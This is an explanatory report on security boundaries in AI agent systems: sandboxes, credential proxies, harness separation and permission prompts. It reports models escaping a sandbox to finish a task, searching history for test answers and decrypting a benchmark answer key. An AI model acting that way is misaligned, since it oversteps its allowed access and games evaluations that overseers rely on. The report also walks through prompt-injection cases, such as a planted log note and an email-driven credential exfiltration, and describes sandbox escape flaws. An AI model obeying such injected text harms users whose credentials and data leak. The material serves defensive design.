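# Trust domains and security boundaries in AI agent systems

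## The parts of an agent system and what it means to trust them

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for writing and repairing software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, runs on its owner's machine and handles mail, calendars, files and shell commands. Such agents need access to things people care about, such as source code, private documents and the passwords to online accounts. They also read a great deal of text written by strangers, and whatever an agent reads can change what it does next.

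Securing an agent system mostly means deciding what each part may access and enforcing barriers between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Many of the concepts date from the 1970s and 1980s, when many users shared one computer. They apply reasonably well to agents, except that a security policy normally describes a program that exists before anyone runs it, while an agent writes its programs as it works.

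### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer types, "The date tests fail. Find out why and fix it." The text goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the Codex harness as the core loop and execution logic underlying every version of the product. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens next in OpenClaw and similar agents, and a coding agent goes through much the same steps.

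The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation, notes saved from previous sessions, and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model returns text containing a structured request, in this case to run the test suite. The harness parses the request, runs the command, appends the output to the list of messages, and calls the model again with the longer list. On later turns, the model may return requests to open a source file, write a short script that prints how the program treats leap years, change two lines, and download a newer version of a library. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its step limit.

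The agent, meaning the model acting in this loop, only produces text, which the harness turns into actions. The resulting commands and scripts are generated code, and they run as ordinary programs. They read and change the filesystem, ideally only the workspace, the folder the developer has opened to the agent. Some need the network, and some need a credential, which is an API key, token, password or SSH key that grants access to a service. Many agents also connect to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Whatever those servers return joins the same list of messages as everything else.

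### Trust domains and security boundaries

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a domain as the set of objects that a principal, the holder of an authorisation, can currently access directly. A trust domain in an agent system is a set of components that can reach the same resources with no enforced check between them. A developer who starts a harness from a terminal, with no further protection, puts the harness, the generated code, the SSH keys and the whole home folder into one trust domain. The leap-year script could read the keys, because the operating system gives it the same access as any other program the developer runs.

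Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, tool execution, memory and file access all operate in one domain. In all four agents they examined closely, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text.

A security boundary is a point where a mechanism outside the untrusted component decides what may pass. The classic example in Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* is the kernel, the core of the operating system, whose memory an ordinary program cannot read or alter. Microsoft recognizes only the boundaries listed in the document, and it excludes the step from administrator to kernel because an administrator can switch the protections off. An agent with administrator rights on a Windows machine therefore has no security boundary between itself and the operating system.

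A sentence in the prompt such as "never read files outside the project" is not a boundary either, because only the model enforces it, and the model is the untrusted component. The weakness lies in how models handle text. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for instructions. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate, and the system may do so. Text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Databases once had a similar confusion of commands and data, and programmers fixed it with queries in which the database can never interpret user input as a command. Current models have no such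 fix, and David C suspects they may never get one.

Model developers have nonetheless made injection much harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to earlier failures. This is strong protection against an attacker with one try, but weaker against one who can keep trying. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can search for and exploit the 1% it misses. Rewording a request does not improve an attacker's odds against a file permission. Anthropic makes the same distinction, saying that defences in the model shape what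 an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it can do.

### A test for assigning trust

Where the boundaries belong depends on who can influence each component's behaviour, what authority it holds, and how much harm its failure would do. Past good behaviour is little reason to trust a component if strangers can influence what it does next. A component that anyone can influence may still need no special protection if it can't do anything of consequence.

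| Component | Who can influence it | Authority it holds | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its developers, and anyone who can change its settings, plugins or program files | Usually everything the user may do | Every check that the harness performs, and everything the user can reach |
| Agent | The user, the model's developer, and the author of any text it reads | Whatever tool calls the harness accepts | Misuse of every available tool |
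| Credentials | Not applicable; what matters is who can read or use them | Whatever the service grants to the holder | Someone else acts as the user until the owner revokes them |
| Generated code | Everyone who can influence the agent, plus the authors of any library it loads | Whatever the operating system allows the process | Theft or destruction of all files and services in reach |
| Filesystem | Everyone who can write to it, including the agent | None of its own, though its contents steer the harness and the agent | Lost or leaked data, and planted instructions that last into later sessions |

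The harness deserves the most trust of the five, but only while the others cannot alter it. Pirch and colleagues describe how add-ons can break this condition. An add-on that can overwrite a helper script, or change where the system looks for programs, can make the harness run something else when it calls a trusted tool by name. Because the harness is only as trustworthy as the code that can rewrite it, its own files and settings belong outside the workspace.

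Generated code can never deserve more trust than the agent that wrote it, and it often deserves less, since it may load packages that neither the agent nor the user has looked at. A harness can inspect an agent's command before running it, but the program that the command starts may open thousands of files that the command never mentioned. The limit therefore has to apply to the running process, not just the text of the command. A sandbox is an execution environment that applies such a limit by restricting the files, network and other processes that code can reach.

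Credentials are the easiest case. Anthropic notes that a credential cannot leak from a sandbox it never enters. Code in the sandbox can still use the credential through a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds it to approved requests.

People tend to forget that the files they protect also influence the agent. Many agents reload saved notes and project instructions at every start, so an injection in one of those files is loaded again each time. Write access to these files deserves more caution than write access to ordinary source code.

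The answers also depend on the setting. An agent that reads only its owner's notes and has no network connection poses a modest risk. If the same agent is given public bug reports to read and a key to the company's servers, the first two columns of the table change greatly, even though the model is the same.

### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic sorts agent failures by origin into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. Users cause harm deliberately or carelessly, for example by running a destructive command they do not understand or by telling the agent to skip a check that annoys them. Outside attackers use the text and tools that reach the agent, as well as conventional flaws in the software around it.

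Misbehaviour by the model covers harmful actions that nobody asked for. In Anthropic's own examples, its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. None of these actions was malicious in any ordinary sense. More capable models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding ways to finish a task that nobody thought to forbid. They may therefore need stricter boundaries, even though they behave better on average.

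The categories can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague by email to give Claude Code a prompt that resembled routine setup work. The prompt included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attack worked because of a false assumption that text typed by the user expresses what the user wants. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and by egress control, which limits the outbound connections a component may make. Both measures work the same way whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

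### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper set out eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The agent repairing the date tests needs the project folder and the test runner, but not the developer's mailbox or the production database. The principle mainly limits the blast radius, the most damage that a failed or hijacked component could do. Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a less often quoted reason, which is that investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The hard part for agents is listing the privileges, since the needs of a task emerge as the work proceeds, so some designs grant access one task at a time.

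Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for it using the example of a travel-planning agent. A user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a result that tells the agent to pay $500 to a stranger. Checking only the user's request would miss this instruction because it arrives later. The paper proposes creating a short-lived agent for each task and passing every message between that agent and the outside world through a firewall with fixed rules.

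Mediation fails if it leaves out some tools, just as it fails if it lapses over time. Pirch and colleagues note that restricting one channel achieves little if another stays open, as when the browsing tool may visit only approved sites but shell commands can connect anywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check. An "always allow" button does this, because the user approves a command in one situation and the harness applies that approval in situations the user has never seen.

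A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with the story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Every component had followed its rules, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

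An agent can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent sorts incoming bug reports and can also push changes to a company's code repository. A stranger's report includes an instruction to change a configuration file, and the agent follows it. The repository accepts the change because the agent's credential is valid, even though the stranger had no right to make it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user, so the user could never give it more authority than the user had. This works because the programmer can decide in advance which capability to use for each output. In an agent, the model makes that choice, and it receives the stranger's words and the owner's in a single stream of text. David C therefore calls language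 models "inherently confusable" and endorses a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound, but applied strictly, it would bar an agent that had read a public bug report from pushing the fix, which is a large part of what people want such agents for.

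### What enforces a boundary

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, helps compare kinds of isolation. Every mechanism that two parties share is a possible path between them, so the strength of a sandbox depends on what the two sides still share and what a flaw in the shared part would expose.

| Mechanism | What both sides still share | What a flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|
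| Checks inside the same process | Memory, the permissions of the process, the kernel | Everything the host process can reach, including credentials in its memory |
| Operating-system process sandbox | The kernel | The whole machine, or whatever an overly broad rule lets through |
| Container | The kernel, and sometimes files from a common image | The host and every other container on it |
| gVisor | The host kernel through a narrow interface, the hardware, sometimes image files | One flaw exposes the sandbox's own restricted process; a second, in the host kernel, exposes the machine |
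| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, emulated devices, the hardware | The host, and through it the other virtual machines |
| Separate computer | The network and any services that both sides use | Those services, and any account whose credentials are on the machine |

Checks inside the same process are quick and can be very precise. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a command shell for agents in which every file, network and credential operation passes through one component that denies requests by default. Commands cannot start outside programs or call the operating system directly. The document calls the shell "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox", because an attacker who exploits a memory flaw in the engine gets inside the host process. For hostile code, it recommends running the shell inside a container or a small virtual machine.

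Process sandboxes use rules that the operating system's kernel enforces. Linux has seccomp, which filters the requests a program may make to the kernel, and Landlock, which limits the files it may open. Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt. These sandboxes start instantly and work on the user's real files, so they are convenient for a coding agent on a laptop. But the program still sends requests to the real kernel, and gVisor's introduction for security researchers warns that one successful request can compromise the host. It adds that a good filter must be tailored to a particular program, and that a filter meant to suit most programs has to leave most of the kernel open. Such tailoring is difficult for agents because nobody knows in advance which programs they will write.

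A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes. From inside it looks like a separate machine, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, considers ordinary containers too weak for generated code because a single kernel flaw can let the code escape. *Tracekit Box* (2026) adds that a kernel bug affects every container sharing that kernel. Microsoft says its own shared-kernel containers are not a security boundary when tenants may be hostile to one another. It is less settled whether virtual machines isolate code better than process sandboxes do. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs, leaves its comparison with Seatbelt, the macOS process sandbox, open because the answer depends on the threat and needs a separate study.

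gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. This substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program in a memory-safe language that reimplements the Linux interface and never passes a request straight through. When sandboxed code asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host kernel hears nothing of it. To break out, an attacker needs a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, and the two have no code in common. The price is slower operation for programs that make many system requests. gVisor also offers little protection against side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points to one such channel: sandboxes started from the same image may read the same underlying files on the host.

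A virtual machine has its own kernel and interacts with the host only through the hypervisor, the software that runs it, and a set of simulated devices. gVisor's introduction calls this the gold standard of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* notes that device simulation can be more complicated than the system requests it replaces, and that the supporting programs on the host often run without a sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reported one tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine no longer contains an agent skilled in hacking, because it offers too much to attack. The usual response is to strip the machine down. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, a hypervisor with very few simulated devices that starts quickly enough to give each job its own machine.

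Anthropic's experience appears to conflict with this finding. It reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable in its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had built itself. The two findings concern different threats. A product team mostly has to worry about mistakes and injected instructions, while the tester had a model with specialist hacking skills attack the virtual machine itself. Established isolation is probably adequate for ordinary products, and their teams would do better to spend their effort reviewing the components they built themselves. The choice of isolation mechanism matters much more when an agent can find new flaws in a hypervisor.

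Using a separate computer removes the shared kernel and hypervisor but leaves the network, which can still be enough for an attack. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a sandbox if a vulnerable service is reachable from inside it.

Where the enforcing software runs matters as much as how strong the boundary is. If a policy program runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, anything that compromises the machine also compromises the program. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines that the processor's hardware isolates from each other and from the host. If an agent takes over its own kernel, its file and network requests still have to pass the supervisor, and it cannot rewrite the logs. On a development board, the prototype reduced file performance and increased delay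 for short messages by less than 15% each, but it reduced network bandwidth by half or more. The supervisor blocks only what the policy forbids. If an agent has permission to send data to a service, it can still send the wrong data there, and the supervisor will log the request and let it through.

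## Vercel's comparison of ways to arrange an agent system

After choosing a strong sandbox, a developer must still decide what to put inside it. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes several ways to arrange the parts of an agent system and ranks them from least to most secure. Ubl and Arora wrote the essay for Vercel, a cloud company that hosts web applications and sells sandboxes for agents. The ranking begins with what they consider today's default, which has no boundaries between the parts.

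### Agents without internal boundaries

OpenClaw is close to this default. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it typically runs with all the privileges of its owner's account, and that its main session has no sandbox unless the owner sets one up. It can also change its own program files, so in theory an injected instruction could make it switch off its security features. If the owner can run administrator commands without a password, a hijacked session could take lasting control of the whole computer.

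In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited OpenClaw's source code to see how often its harness goes wrong. The audit covered the parts of the harness that assemble the prompt, parse the model's reply, start the chosen tool, load add-ons, save notes to memory, make network requests and check permissions. The paper also names two similar agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, but the audit did not cover them.

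The team collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 for which it could recover the vulnerable code. Of these, 12 were officially rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, and the most common kinds of flaw were familiar.

| Kind of flaw | Advisories | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | Nobody can get around the permission check |
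| Path traversal | 31 | A file path stays inside the folder meant for it |
| Command injection | 30 | Text inserted into a command cannot become a command |
| Improper access control | 21 | Each caller has only the access intended for it |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | The agent fetches only addresses it is supposed to reach |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | Some other part of the program has already checked the caller |
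| Resource exhaustion | 17 | Inputs have a reasonable size |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | The list of forbidden items covers every dangerous one |
| Symlink following | 15 | A file name leads to the file it appears to name |

Web applications have had most of these problems for decades, but they matter more in OpenClaw because every stage of the harness runs with the same privileges. The parser only needs to read text, yet its process can open a shell, read any of the owner's files and use the saved passwords. If a flaw in the parser lets an attacker run code, the attacker gets all of that access, because the harness has no internal boundary to contain the fault.

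The missing boundary matters most for flaws that let an attacker run code or choose which file to open. Not every flaw allows a complete takeover. Two thirds of the advisories were rated medium or low, and an error message that leaks one key exposes only that key.

The advisories are also better evidence than raw scanner output. Zhang and colleagues wrote 47 rules for the code scanner Semgrep and 30 for another, CodeQL, using only advisories published before April. They tested the rules on 217 later advisories, counting a flaw as found if the scanner flagged any file that the fix changed. Detection rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. On the current OpenClaw code, however, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 that a reviewer inspected were correct.

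*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar experience with another scanner, which produced 680 findings on OpenClaw. Automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. Fixing individual bugs won't remove that trust. Limiting what a plugin can reach requires arranging the system's components differently.

### Four actors and a trusted harness

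Ubl and Arora divide an agent system into four actors: the agent, its secrets, the generated code, and the environment, including the filesystem. They trust the agent little and generated code even less, since that code can do anything its programming language allows. Secrets do nothing by themselves, but they are included because the comparison depends on which other components can access them. The environment needs protection from the agent and the code it generates.

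The whole scheme relies on the harness, although it is not one of the four. Ubl and Arora treat it as the software around the agent, which a company builds, tests and deploys like any other backend service, and they would trust it to the same degree. The harness can hold a database password and run a query for the agent without showing the agent the password. They also want tools to be as narrow as possible, so that a support agent gets a tool that can reach only one customer's records.

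The split between agent and harness is useful only if the harness doesn't automatically trust the agent's requests. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a harness design for coding agents, treats every tool call as untrusted because the model that produced it has read trusted and untrusted text together. The harness checks each call against permissions stored outside the conversation, where nothing the model reads can change them. It also treats configuration files inside the project as untrusted, since any contributor can edit them.

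### One log file in five arrangements

Ubl and Arora use the example of an agent that investigates a fault on a live service and reads its log file. An attacker has planted a note among the connection errors, saying that the billing service has moved and that someone should run a connectivity check. The check would actually send an SSH key and a set of cloud credentials to the attacker's server. Many current models would probably notice the trick, but the comparison assumes that the agent is fooled and writes a script to run the check.

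When everything is in one trust domain, the script runs with the same access as the harness, finds both credentials and sends them out. It could also delete data, alter the harness or connect to any other service the machine can reach. The harness may ask the user to confirm before the script starts, but nothing limits the script once it is running.

The next arrangement moves the credentials behind a proxy, which acts as a credential broker, and changes nothing else. The script can no longer steal the cloud credentials, because they aren't in any file it can open. It can still send its own requests to the cloud service, and the proxy will add the credential to them, which makes the proxy a confused deputy. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub token that works only on GitHub's own domain. An agent could use it to post a company's private code on a public GitHub page, and the domain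 rule would allow this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

The proxy also protects less than Ubl and Arora suggest. It adds credentials to web requests, but the log example includes an SSH key, and SSH is a different protocol. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* lists SSH among the kinds of traffic that can pass through unmodified, so the key would have to stay on the machine unless the team replaced it with a web token. The harness supplies the proxy's credentials and rules. If it runs beside the generated code with the same rights, a hostile script might read the credentials on their way to the proxy or change the rules. The protection therefore depends on setting up the proxy from somewhere the script cannot reach.

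Many teams would instead put the harness and the generated code together in one virtual machine. Ubl and Arora discuss this option but leave it out of their ranking because they consider it natural but insufficient. In the log example, it keeps the script from damaging the host or finding the SSH key, since the developer's home folder is outside the machine. But the harness needs a key to call the model and often holds others for its tools, and these are all inside the machine with the script.

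The hypervisor checks only requests that leave the virtual machine, so it can't stop the script from reading the harness's files when both run in the same machine. A team could run them under different user accounts, but coding agents often need administrator rights to install software, and an administrator can read the files of both accounts. In the rules for a public test of its sandbox, Vercel (2026) assumes that hostile code controls everything inside the virtual machine, including its kernel, in which case nothing inside the machine can protect the harness.

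Anthropic ran into this problem in its own hosted service. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness, the session log and the generated code at first shared one container with the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get the agent to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token, so it moved the harness out of the container instead.

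Nuno Campos of Witan Labs points out another drawback of a shared sandbox in Chase (2026), *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*. If the agent runs inside the sandbox, no part of it can have more privileges than its shell. For example, if the agent has a tool for fetching web pages, the sandbox must allow web access, so every script the agent writes can fetch pages too. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the web tool can have access that the scripts lack.

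In the fourth arrangement, the harness and its secrets are kept in one place, and the workspace and generated code are in a separate virtual machine. The harness sends commands to that machine and receives text back. The planted script still runs, but it has no credentials to find. Ubl and Arora recommend creating a new machine for each execution and destroying it afterwards, so that one program cannot access what another left behind.

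Making sure that such a machine holds no credentials takes some care. Cloud providers often give a virtual machine its own identity, which works as a credential for other services in the same account. A team that searches only files and settings for passwords could miss it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) includes the absence of such an identity among the properties that a team can test from inside the sandbox.

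Some generated code needs to log in to a service, for example to download a private software library. The fifth arrangement therefore keeps the two machines separate and puts a credential broker at the edge of the sandbox. The broker adds credentials to the code's requests and overwrites any that the code supplies in the same field, so an attacker cannot substitute one. The script from the log file still has no credentials to copy, but until someone stops it, it can use every service for which the broker adds one.

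The table compares the five arrangements, assuming that the sandbox works as designed and nobody has left a credential in the workspace.

| Arrangement | Can an attacker copy a credential? | Misuse one during the run? | Reach the harness? | Damage the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials behind a proxy | Only those the proxy does not cover, if its setup is out of reach | Yes, through the proxy | Yes | Yes |
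| Harness and generated code in one sandbox | Yes, any inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate sandboxes | No | Only through the harness's tools | Only through text sent back to it | No |
| Separate sandboxes plus a proxy | No | Yes, through the proxy or the harness's tools | Only through text sent back to it | No |

### Testing the ranking

Vercel has a commercial interest in this comparison. The essay recommends running the harness on one Vercel product and the generated code on another, and it ends by announcing that Vercel Sandbox now supports credential injection. It reports no attacks on the arrangements and no measurements of them. The case for separating generated code from the harness is still strong, because it follows from what a boundary can check, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion after running the two together. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* puts the boundary in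 the same place and describes a harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes.

The top of the ranking is harder to defend. Ubl and Arora call separate sandboxes with a proxy the strongest arrangement, but their own captions show that it gives generated code more authority than separate sandboxes alone. The proxy lets the code use every secret it has a rule for, while code in separate sandboxes alone can't use any. Adding a proxy is better than putting a password in the sandbox, as a busy team might otherwise do. But if the code only has to sort a spreadsheet or run tests, leaving the proxy out is more consistent with least privilege.

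Neither a proxy alone nor one shared sandbox is safer in every case. A proxy protects the credentials but leaves the host exposed, while a shared sandbox does the reverse. The sandbox probably protects more on a laptop full of private documents. The proxy protects more on a rented server that holds only a key to the company's customer database, as long as the proxy's rules limit what the key can be used for.

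The February ranking also leaves out the network. In the separate sandbox, the planted script finds no credentials, but it can still send out the log file, the source code and any customer data in the workspace. Vercel addressed this six months later in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, where Tuttle (2026) wrote, "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." Without limits on outbound traffic, the script could also probe a company's internal services or attack other systems on the internet without escaping its virtual machine.

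Vercel Sandbox has a firewall that runs on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot change it. But according to Vercel, the default policy allows unrestricted access to the internet. A developer who follows the advice on separation but keeps this default protects the credentials and leaves the data exposed. An allowlist reduces the risk, but an attacker may still be able to upload data to an approved service. Tuttle suggests changing the policy as the work proceeds, for instance by allowing access to a package registry during setup and removing it before any generated code runs.

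*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) reports that, in its tests of agents that write code, isolation did not stop attacks that used only what the sandbox permits. Separating the machines doesn't restrict the agent's ordinary tools either. If the harness offers a tool that issues refunds, an attacker could use the planted note to request one, and the harness would issue it with its own credentials, without a script or any use of the sandbox. Whichever arrangement a team chooses, it needs narrow tools and checks on each call to deal with such attacks.

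The scheme's weakest assumption may be that the harness can be trusted like an ordinary backend service. The OpenClaw advisories concern this kind of software. Even with separate sandboxes, the harness reads the text that the generated code returns, and it holds the secrets. If a flaw in its parser let some of that text run as code, the second virtual machine would not protect the secrets. A company's own harness may be much smaller and better reviewed than OpenClaw, but it needs that review more than any other part of the system.

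Anthropic's design goes further than Vercel's on this point. When an agent uses a customer's own tool, the harness contacts a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right credential from a vault and calls the outside service. Anthropic says the harness never receives any credentials. An attacker who took over the harness could still make any request the session allows, but would find no credentials there to steal and use later.

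Even the "No" entries in the table depend on software that can fail. In August 2026, Vercel opened a two-week contest with a $1 million prize pool for researchers who could break its sandbox. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that one of them found a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux on which Vercel's virtual machines depend, and that Vercel's chief executive confirmed it in early October. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) says that a security company reported another flaw later that month, this time in the network filter, that could let data out to destinations the policy did not allow. Separate trust domains are still safer than a shared one, where an attacker needs no such flaw, but the two discoveries suggest keeping valuable data out of any sandbox that doesn't need it, however good the sandbox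 is.

### What separation costs

Compatibility is the most immediate problem with sandboxing on a developer's own machine. Ubl and Arora write that few people use the sandboxed modes of desktop coding agents because some software doesn't work properly inside them. A project may rely on a local database, a particular compiler or files elsewhere on the disk. Ubl and Arora expect fewer problems in the cloud, where a company can prepare a virtual machine for the kind of program the agent will write.

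A credential broker has compatibility problems. To add a credential to an encrypted request, it has to decrypt the connection and encrypt it again with its own certificate. Most programs accept this because the sandbox installs the certificate, but a program that keeps a separate list of trusted certificates needs extra configuration. Vercel also cannot inject credentials into connections to Postgres databases, so generated code that queries one directly needs a password inside the sandbox. Having the harness run the query is safer but requires building and maintaining another tool.

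When the agent runs outside the sandbox, every command has to travel over a network to the sandbox. Chase calls this delay the main downside of keeping the agent outside, and it adds up when an agent runs many small commands. A sandbox that keeps its files and variables between commands can reduce the number of trips. Chase works at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and people from two sandbox companies reviewed his article. He still presents the shared arrangement as a reasonable choice for agents closely tied to their environment.

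Anthropic found that separating the harness from the container made its sessions start much faster. In the old design, every session waited for a container before the model could begin, even if it never ran any code. In the new design, a container starts only when the agent needs one. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions, fell by more than 90%. These figures measure only the start of a session, not the speed of individual commands. If commands became slower, an agent that makes hundreds of small edits might lose some of the time it gained at the start.

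Splitting the system into more parts also means more to build. Developers have to create and remove the sandboxes, move files in and out, keep the network rules current and decide what happens if a machine disappears halfway through a task. Anthropic acknowledges that its single container avoided much of this work, since the agent edited files directly and there were no interfaces between services to design. Ubl and Arora describe the change as straightforward because agents already call their tools through a layer of software that can send the work elsewhere, but that accounts only for sending the commands, not for the other work.

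However, the single container was harder to repair. A bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same from outside, and engineers often couldn't open the container to investigate because it held customers' data. After the split, a dead container produces a failed tool call, and the harness can request a replacement. The session log is stored separately, so if the harness crashes, a new one can continue from the last recorded event.

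How much of this is worth doing depends on who a failure would harm. Anthropic notes in its deployment advice that a developer using Claude Code on a laptop has different needs from a company that processes data for many customers. The company should generally accept the cost of separate machines, since text planted by one customer could otherwise expose another's data. A developer working alone can start with a proxy, which Ubl and Arora say a team can add without changing how the other parts run. A proxy alone would leave the developer's files exposed, so a sandbox for generated code is the sensible next step if the agent reads anything written by strangers.

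## Claude Code and the limits of asking the user for approval

Claude Code usually runs on a developer's own computer, with the developer's files, shell and network connection. Without further protection, everything is in one trust domain, which is Ubl and Arora's starting arrangement. At launch, Anthropic used what it calls the simplest possible defence. The agent could read files freely, but the harness required the user's approval before any write, shell command or network access. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command, know what a deletion command does, and already install strangers' packages several times a week.

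Even an attentive developer sees only part of what an approval allows. Anthropic now says in its security documentation that in manual mode, only a permission prompt enforces the boundary of the working folder, so an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user can. Approving a test run also allows whatever the code in the test files does.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when users pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of the launch, and its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence of how much attention users pay. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting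 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Plans leave more room for disagreement than single commands, but the gap suggests people read some requests closely.

The article also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

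The testers had little to lose, because the code and the machine weren't theirs, so the experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own projects. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

Many users had also found ways to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program the agent writes, so they effectively approved everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. For these users, the original boundary had largely disappeared, though the product still offered it.

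### What the operating-system sandbox restricts

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox for shell commands that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the command and to every process it starts. The table lists the defaults in Anthropic's current documentation.

| Access | What a sandboxed command may do by default | What remains exposed |
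|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the whole computer, apart from a few denied folders | SSH keys, cloud credentials and private documents, unless the user denies access to them |
| Writing | Change the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but not Claude Code's own settings | Source code and other files in the workspace |
| Network | Connect only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks host names against an allowlist that starts empty | Any readable data, once the user has approved a domain that can receive it |

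The file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked command that can read an SSH key does little harm if it can't send the key anywhere, so the open reading policy relies mostly on the network proxy to protect such files. If the command could change any file, it might alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network access instead.

The sandbox is off by default, and it covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user decides, so a tired user can still approve access that the sandbox blocked. A setting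 turns off these retries.

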